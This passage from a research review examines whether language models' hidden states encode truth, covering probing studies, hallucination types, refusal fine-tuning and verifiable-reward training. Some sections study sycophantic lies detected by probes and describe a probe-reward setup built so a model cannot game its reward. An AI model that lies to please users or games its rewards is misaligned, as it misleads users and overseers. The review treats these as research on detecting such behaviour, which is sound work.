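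We then try four new affirmative sentences. The true ones have states $(3,1)$ and $(2,1)$ and score 4.5 and 0.5. The false ones have states $(2.5,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and score 1.5 and −4.5. AUROC is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true sentence scores higher, which here is three of four, or 0.75.

This probe fails on negated sentences. "Paris is not the capital of France" is false but names things that go together, so its state might be $(4,0)$, which scores 7.5. "Paris is not the capital of Japan" is true, with a state of $(0,1)$ and a score of −7.5. The AUROC on such sentences is 0 because the probe mostly learned to detect association, even though the second number in the model's state does represent truth. If we add an equal number of negated sentences to the training set, the true sentences average $(2,1)$ and the false ones $(2,0)$, so $\theta$ becomes $(0,1)$ and the probe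 detects only truth. A probe may therefore succeed by detecting something other than truth, or fail even though the model represents truth.

### The first probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. The statements covered six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and they always tested the network on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer of Llama 2-7b, it classified 83 percent of statements correctly on average, ranging from 69 percent for elements to 92 percent for cities. The prompting methods they tried got 54 to 56 percent. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) closely reproduced these figures.

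They also criticised the data. Azaria and Mitchell had made most of their false statements by swapping in random values, which produced absurd claims, such as that zebras fly. Azaria and Mitchell also did not check whether the model had learned the true facts. On 245 sentences that an older model, OPT-6.7b, had written itself, their probe was at most 64 percent accurate, or 71 percent with a tuned threshold. Servedio and colleagues built harder datasets, choosing falsehoods that the model itself found plausible and leaving out facts it seemed not to know. They also collected models' answers to ordinary questions. Their results only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and probes still had difficulty generalising to text that models had generated.

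Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without any labels. They gave a probe pairs of statements, $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trained it to minimise

$$\bigl(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\bigr)^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities toward adding up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 50 percent for everything. Accuracy was often above 80 percent, but it was only 62 percent on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the design chatbots now use.

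Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on LLaMA 30b with negated sentences, which Azaria and Mitchell's data had mostly lacked. The supervised probes had classified more than 80 percent of common facts correctly. Their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent on negated versions, even when the training data included the original statements and some labelled negations on another topic. Burns and colleagues' method met its consistency conditions almost perfectly but was only 50 to 57 percent accurate.

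This is strong evidence that those probes were not detecting truth, but weaker evidence that LLaMA had no truth signal, for the reason the two-number example shows. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for truth directions and tested whether shifting hidden states along them made a model's true-or-false judgements worse. They also had trouble with negation. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, and count this as weak evidence against uniformity.

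More capable models seem to handle negation better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

| Model | Successful topics |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
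| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues tried four types of probe and got similar results with all of them on the more capable models, so they argue that the earlier failures lay in the language models rather than the probes. As a control, they replaced the weights of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. On one topic, this lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes could not have created that difference, so it must have come from pretraining.

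The largest model's "six out of six" result is less impressive than it sounds, because an AUROC just above 0.5 is barely better than guessing and the training and test sentences contained the same facts. The experiment therefore mainly tests coherence, and provides little evidence about whether a probe for cities would work for medicine.

### When probes and answers disagree

If a probe gets a question right that the model gets wrong, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows better than it says. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this with two small older models and three sets of questions. They compared a linear probe with the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. These are the percentages right:

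| Questions | GPT-2 XL answer | GPT-2 XL probe | GPT-J answer | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes always did better than the model's answers, but the two confidently contradicted each other often only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements elsewhere, one of the two was unsure. Often the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was nearly undecided, so much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. Sometimes the answer was right and the probe was unsure. On SciQ, averaging GPT-J's answer probabilities with the probe's raised accuracy to 90.5 percent, so the answers contained information the probe lacked.

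Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers. The fine-tuned model beat the probe of the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. So fine-tuning could make the model's answers about as accurate as the probe, at least on the kind of questions it was trained on. Both methods used many labelled examples, while the original model had none, which makes the probe's lead over the original answers less surprising.

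### Whether one direction works for every subject

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested whether a probe trained on one task works on another. They had three open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Most probes did much worse on tasks they weren't trained on. The probes' directions also had little in common, with cosine similarities mostly below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

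Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh did not solve the problem, and neither did searching for the best weighted combination of the six separate directions. But probes trained on one of three general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) did work on the other two. This exception is important to the objection, which is about facts such as birthdays. An arithmetic error is a different kind of mistake from recalling a date incorrectly, so it isn't surprising that the two are related to different internal states.

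*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found much broader transfer using statements instead of answers. The study covered five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained only on facts about the world could also distinguish true from false claims about fictional characters such as Frodo.

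They found two sharp exceptions: sycophancy, and statements made under the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". In the second case, the researchers counted false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and true ones as lies. A probe that detected literal truth would get these backwards and have an AUROC near 0, while one that detected compliance with the user's expectation would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on both sets, which is hard to reconcile with a signal for literal truth that holds in every context.

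A single probe trained on all the sets nevertheless did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that earlier researchers were wrong to infer from failed transfer that no general direction exists. To separate the two kinds, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this several times. They then trained single-domain probes on what was left. These probes still worked well on their own domain, but their accuracy on the others was close to chance.

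They also question cosine similarity as a measure. Their hidden states had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably in fewer than 100, so two probes can differ greatly in dimensions that make no difference to any score. They weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

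This accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. Some of the right angles that Azizian and colleagues found may therefore be less meaningful than they look, but this does not change the finding that probes failed to transfer.

A probe that works in every domain it was trained on may still not have found a truth signal that those domains share. Suppose truth shifts the hidden state along a different direction $u_i$ in each domain, and these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The probe $\theta=u_1+\dots+u_k$ then works in all $k$ domains, because $\theta\cdot u_i=1$, but it is useless in a new domain with direction $u_{k+1}$, because $\theta\cdot u_{k+1}=0$. Azizian and colleagues found something like this, since one probe trained on all seven tasks worked about as well as the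 sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. However, their probes also transferred between the five kinds of truth without joint training, which is better evidence for a shared signal.

### A signal for neither true nor false

Most of these probes classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third class for such statements. Let $K$ be what the model has learned. A statement $\phi$ is true for the model if $P(\phi\mid K)$ reaches some threshold, false if $P(\neg\phi\mid K)$ reaches it, and neither if both fall short.

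One study tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements that no model could have learned, because they were about invented cities, drugs, diseases and words, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false. Probes with three classes did substantially better, and the best of them also transferred better to other subjects. That probe used every token instead of only the last, since "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a statement could score low for truth without scoring high for falsehood.

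A model would need something like this signal for "neither" to decline to give Kalai's birthday. But the probe might only be detecting the unfamiliar spelling of invented names. Kalai's name is real, and a model could have plenty of information about him and lack only the date. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers should check the result with more natural examples. Other work on whether hidden states track recall is more directly relevant.

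### Whether models use the signal

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and reached the most favourable conclusion so far. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their hidden states along a probe's direction (steering) reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across domains, though this consistency is open to the same doubt about combined probes.

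However, steering has small effects on factual answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. Steering mostly raised the relative probability of answers that were already more likely, and it had hardly any effect where the wrong answer was initially more likely.

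This counts against the idea that models use a general truth signal when they answer, but it isn't enough to defend premise 3. Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state is crude, whereas fine-tuning can change how later layers respond to a difference. The result does suggest that developers shouldn't expect to correct many wrong answers merely by strengthening an existing signal.

### What post-training does to the signal

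Fine-tuning may also shift the internal states it is supposed to use. Ying and colleagues studied this with science and mathematics questions. They first recorded a model's answer, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They compared these cases with others that had the same question and user biography but in which the model kept its answer.

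Ying and colleagues then tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Probes trained on sycophantic lies still detected them almost perfectly in the chat version of the largest model, so post-training had moved the signal for these lies away from the signal for ordinary falsehoods without erasing it. Ying and colleagues think this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

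That explanation is plausible but unproven. The comparison covers everything developers did between the base and chat versions, so we can't attribute the change to human feedback alone. Some of the "lies" may also reflect a change in what the model represents as true, since deferring to a mathematician about mathematics is often sensible. If so, a probe for that representation should not flag them. Post-training also doesn't seem to damage the signal for plain statements, because in Bao and colleagues' test the instruct version of the largest model did slightly better than its base version.

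### The version of premise 3 that survives

Premise 3 is false if read literally. Pretraining gives capable models hidden states that differ between true and false statements about well-documented facts, and a simple probe can often use this difference to tell them apart on topics the probe wasn't trained on. The largest open models in these experiments have 70 billion parameters and are well behind the best current models, so newer models may do better.

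Researchers have not found a truth signal in language models that works in every domain and context and that the models' answers depend on. By premise 2, the lack of such a signal would limit how far fine-tuning generalises. Training on some factual questions could improve answers to similar ones, as the transfer between general-knowledge datasets suggests, but a developer would have no reason to assume that the improvement extends to arithmetic or to conversations in which a user insists on a wrong answer.

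Nearly all the labelled statements in these studies are ones on which the training corpus, educated opinion and the truth agree. A probe that separates the true statements from the false ones could therefore be detecting what the corpus supports rather than what is true. If so, fine-tuning that relied on the same internal state would make a model repeat myths that the corpus supports with more confidence.

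## Errors that internal signals barely separate from facts

A model's false answers can help show whether its hidden states track truth or only what the corpus supports, because the corpus supports some false answers better than others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of two small models by how the models had produced them, then fine-tuned the models to refuse questions they had got wrong. This tests premise 3 together with premise 2 (that fine-tuning can build a general behaviour only on a difference the model can detect).

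### Errors with and without an association

The names of Barack Obama and Chicago often occur together, so a model learns to associate them. Cheang and colleagues point out that this association can produce a true sentence or a false one, such as that Obama was born in Chicago. Their example of a true sentence, "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", is in fact false and resembles the errors they describe. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so replacing "studied" with "taught" would make it true. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston has no such association, and may say that she was born in Portland simply because Portland is a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues call Obama's false birthplace an associated hallucination and Johnston's an unassociated one.

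For the experiment itself, they had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. When a model recalls such a fact, its early layers build up information about the person at the tokens of the name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. The researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution $P$ before blocking and $Q$ after it:

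$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence between the model's predictions with and without the subject's name is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, if they don't overlap. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 60 percent when it can use Obama's name and 2 percent when it can't. Counting every other continuation as a single outcome, the divergence is 0.23. If the probability of Portland drops only from 5 percent to 4 percent without Johnston's name, the divergence is 0.0003. Cheang and colleagues counted an error as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

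The sorting is imprecise. The cut-off is an average, so some correct answers fall below it too. Three of the four relations also ask for a person's name, and a model could guess a father's surname from his child's, relying heavily on the name without recalling anything about the person. But such guesses should be about as common for obscure people as for famous ones, whereas associated errors are more common for famous people. Among the least popular of three groups of people, judged by Wikipedia page views, 1 percent of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated.

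Unassociated errors therefore look much like the guesses that Kalai and colleagues' theorem predicts for facts the corpus seldom or never states. The model also spreads its probability over many possible answers when it makes an unassociated error, but concentrates it on a few when it makes an associated error or answers correctly.

Cheang and colleagues then tried to tell each kind of error from correct answers, using probes and two simpler signals. These are the AUROC values for LLaMA-3-8B:

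| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The best probe caught 87 percent of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging about 8 percent of correct answers. For associated errors, at the same cut-off, it caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 32 percent. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed did no better, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors. Mistral's results were similar.

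Some of this similarity comes from the method, because selecting the errors that depend most on the name also selects errors that resemble recall. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results partly follow from this selection. However, the selection did not rule out a separate truth signal. If the model's hidden states had encoded that its answer about Obama's birthplace was false, the last-token probe had 2,000 labelled examples from which to learn that signal. The probe's AUROC of 0.69 is reliably above chance, so there may be a weak truth signal. For these models, premise 3 is false for most errors but close to true for those that come from a strong association.

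### What refusal training picks up

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 correct answers and on refusals that replaced 1,000 errors. For one version of LLaMA, the replaced errors were all unassociated. When tested on new questions, this version refused 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors before fine-tuning, 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly.

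The model refused slightly more often on questions it had answered correctly than on those where an association had misled it, but only by three questions in 200. Its training had taught it to refuse when it recalled nothing, and it recalls something in both cases. Kang and colleagues' copies of Llama 2 had similarly learned to abstain when a question was unfamiliar.

We can apply these rates to all of LLaMA's answers. The counts in the last column are arithmetic, not a result that Cheang and colleagues report:

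| Original answer | Number | Refused after training | Answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 29.5% | 2,472 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 28% | 1,012 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 82% | 1,329 |

Before training, about 71 percent of the model's answers were wrong. After training, it would give nearly three quarters fewer false answers, but about 49 percent of its remaining answers would be wrong, and it would refuse about 1,030 questions it had answered correctly. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a false answer is. The remaining errors would also be worse on the whole. Associated errors would make up 43 percent of them, up from 16 percent before training, and users have less reason to suspect these errors because they concern well-known people. Even if a model refused on every unassociated error and nowhere else, 29 percent of its remaining answers would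 be wrong.

Training LLaMA directly on associated errors hardly helped, as it then refused only 33 percent of new questions of this kind. Cheang and colleagues argue that the hidden states for associated errors differ from person to person, so there is no common pattern to learn, whereas those for unassociated errors are alike because little information about the person reaches the last token.

This is good evidence for premise 2, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't correct associated errors. The training was light, with a single pass over 2,000 examples and small add-on weights, and the probe's result suggests the models could have learned a little more. The models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they completed short sentences about four relations without reasoning first. A model that writes out what it knows about Obama's early life before answering might notice that he was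 born in Honolulu.

### A signal for familiar names

Other researchers have found a component of the mechanism that seems to decide whether a model answers at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary,

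$$x \approx b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and nearly all the coefficients $a_j(x)$ are zero for any given input. Researchers can then look for a direction $d_j$ that is active only when the text has some particular property.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if a model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. For each direction, they calculated the difference between the share of known entities and the share of unknown entities on which it was active. They kept the directions that separated known from unknown entities well for all four types, and these were mostly in the middle layers. The best direction for unknown entities was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player with an ordinary name, and on the misspelt "Michael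 Joordan". The best one for known entities was active on LeBron James. So the signal does not depend on strange spelling, which was a possible problem with the invented words in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiment.

The directions also affect what the model does. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions. The added vector was about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Altering the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced refusals about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

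For premise 2, it matters that Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, which nobody had taught to refuse. Google's fine-tuning included examples of refusals, and it appears to have connected refusing to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. The unknown-entity direction also weakens the attention that carries facts from a name to the end of the prompt. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that little of this information flows when a model makes an unassociated error.

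A commercial model appears to have a similar mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, they found a circuit that makes the model decline questions by default, and features for known entities that inhibit that circuit. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which Claude at first declined to answer about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but the researchers could override this by injecting signals of familiarity.

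Such a mechanism fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model can't answer the question about him. The same error could easily happen with Kalai's birthday, since a signal that he is known would push a model towards giving a date even if his birthday never appeared in its training data.

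Even when the model has an answer, the signal isn't evidence that the answer is true. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and that steering with entity-recognition features works on this false belief as it does on true ones. Ferrando and colleagues found other directions that seem to represent uncertainty and predict wrong answers, which may be closer to what a developer needs.

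A known-entity signal would explain why associated errors are so hard to refuse, since most of the people involved are familiar to the model. Neither group tested this link directly, which would require checking whether the known-entity direction is active on Cheang and colleagues' associated errors.

### Right answers that the model does not give

The evidence so far suggests that a model's internal states show whether it is recalling something but give little indication of whether what it recalls is right. However, some experiments find traces of the right answer in a model that gives a wrong one.

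Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked at the first token of the answer to factual questions in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A model scores each possible token $v$ by multiplying its final hidden state $h$ with a vector $w_v$ for that token. Between the right token $a$ and its strongest rival $b$, the margin is

$$M=\langle h,w_a\rangle-\langle h,w_b\rangle ,$$

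and the model picks the wrong token if $M$ is negative. The same scoring can be applied to hidden states from the middle layers, a technique known as the logit lens. Ruscio and Thompson called the right token readable if it scored higher there than up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type.

By this test, the right token was readable in 23 to 42 percent of the failures, depending on the model. Picking one of the nine candidates at random would succeed 11 percent of the time. A trained probe found the right token in 27 to 31 percent of failures, while a control probe trained on random labels found it in only 10 to 15 percent. So in a substantial minority of errors, the middle of the computation contains some information about the right answer.

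It is less clear that anyone could use this signal. A failure counted as readable if the right token outscored the decoys, even if it scored below the wrong token the model chose. Ruscio and Thompson could make the model choose the right token in 83 to 92 percent of all failures by raising that token's score to a level typical of successful answers. But they had to know the answer to do this, and only 30 to 38 percent of the full answers then came out right. Readable failures were no easier to repair than others, and Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating readability as a belief.

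Their experiment with rephrased prompts is more persuasive. For each model, they found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts in which the model answered a question correctly with one formatting and wrongly with another. They copied the last token's hidden state, about three quarters of the way through the network, from the successful run into the failing one. This produced the right first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the copied state came from a different question. The model evidently stored the fact, and a trivial change in the prompt determined whether it answered correctly. Fine-tuning can plausibly improve answers like these, as it did when Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on facts it had answered correctly only some of the time.

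Larger models also fail to use facts they have. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description of a scientist and two similar people to choose between. The description fits both people except for one decisive fact. In a simplified example, the scientist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. A model that follows the association between relativity and Einstein wrongly picks Einstein. Hu and colleagues also asked each model about the decisive fact separately for each scientist.

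The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They are more capable than the models in the other experiments here, though developers have since released stronger ones. They chose wrongly 2.5 to 37 percent of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. In 36 to 80 percent of those errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Claude's error rate fell from 24 percent with little reasoning to 6 percent with more. DeepSeek's fell by a similar proportion, but GPT-5.2's fell only slightly and Gemini's did not improve. Giving the models both scientists' profiles removed nearly all the errors.

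Hu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how often its association appeared in pretraining compared with the correct answer's association. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Models also made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which rules out the simplest version of the idea. An association between a specific person and an award or institution could still be responsible, but nobody can measure how often it appears in the training data of these commercial models.

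This failure differs from the one about Obama's birthplace because the model can produce the decisive fact when asked. But the hidden states were again a weak signal of the error. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three detectors based on hidden states had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.66, while a method that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.987. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model might do part of that comparison by generating and answering questions about each candidate before it gives its answer.

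### A probe as the reward

Macijauskas had tried rewarding a model based on its hidden states, using yes-or-no questions. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to long answers full of factual claims, using Gemma 3 12B. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models.

In their system, one probe finds the claims in an answer and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses these scores as the main part of the reward. All the probes learned from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked with web search. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not increase its reward by altering its own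 hidden states.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but the fine-tuned model made only 10 percent fewer without help from the probes as it wrote. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less common, and 13 points came from repairing individual claims. These figures depend on generating 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and keeping the best. Even the untrained model made about 25 percent fewer later errors when the system inserted its repairs.

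A 10 percent reduction is modest, but the model did not achieve it by saying less. It averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. The probes also judged the model's repairs better than the model did. When the researchers chose the best of 256 repairs by probe score, the success rate was nearly 15 points higher than when they had Gemma grade the same repairs in words. This supports the view that models contain information about errors that doesn't appear in what they write. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, suggests possible reasons, including that earlier training rewarded fluent, confident answers and that the model may check a fact in a part of the network with little influence on what it writes.

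The experiment is evidence against premise 3 and, less directly, against premise 4, since the probe's scores track truth to some extent. They do so only because Gemini first looked the claims up, and the hidden states make it possible to extend those checks cheaply to new claims. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,000. Gemini also judged the final results, so any mistakes it makes consistently would go unnoticed both in the original checks and in the final results, although the researchers audited some of its labels by hand.

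The probe that flags false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, far above what Cheang and colleagues obtained for associated errors. In use, about 85 percent of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56 percent of the false claims in the trained model's answers. If the ones it missed are mostly associated errors, a reward based on such a probe would leave them in place. The main results do not separate associated errors from other errors.

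## Rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check the answer. A developer then needs neither the probes that Prasad and colleagues used in their reward nor another model to look up claims for training them. Premise 4, that the signals used in fine-tuning do not measure truth, is weakest here, so these subjects offer the best case for fine-tuning. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no human feedback, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an improvement on RLHF.

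### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic loop. The model receives a question and writes several candidate solutions. A program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto standard. It compares each solution with the others in its group. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

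$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each solution in proportion to its advantage, or to lower it if the advantage is negative. With eight solutions to a problem, the advantages are:

| Right solutions | Advantage of a right one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

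Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct solution. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The program checks only the final answer, but the advantage applies to the whole solution, including the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that this favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. If one solution in five is sound, and sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 10 percent, the average advantage in a large group is +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning.

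This holds only on average, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. When Wen, Liu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, it eventually got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. Their argument also applies to anything else that accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones, and they use it to explain why solutions grow longer during training.

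The method doesn't require the model to know in advance which of its solutions is right, because the program supplies that information. Premise 2 still applies to new problems, where no program is available. But a mathematical problem contains what the model needs to solve it, so an approach that worked on one problem can work on the next.

### How far the results have come

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematical problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent in a single run, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, and Anthropic's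 Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent, according to an OpenAI table reproduced by Vellum.

The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch released a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the earlier failures may have been due to faulty problems. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the earlier set, with their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's score, since the model solved 55 percent of the problems Epoch had held back from OpenAI and 25 percent of those OpenAI could see.

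Newer results go beyond problems with known answers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contain no unproved steps. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the intended problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

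OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). An ordinary written proof takes effort to check. When OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A program can check such a proof once somebody has formalised it in Lean.

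These results come from whole systems, of which fine-tuning is only one part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining and alignment as well as reinforcement learning. Computation at answer time also affects the results. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs but eight different problems in total, and the models in Epoch's comparison could search the web and execute code.

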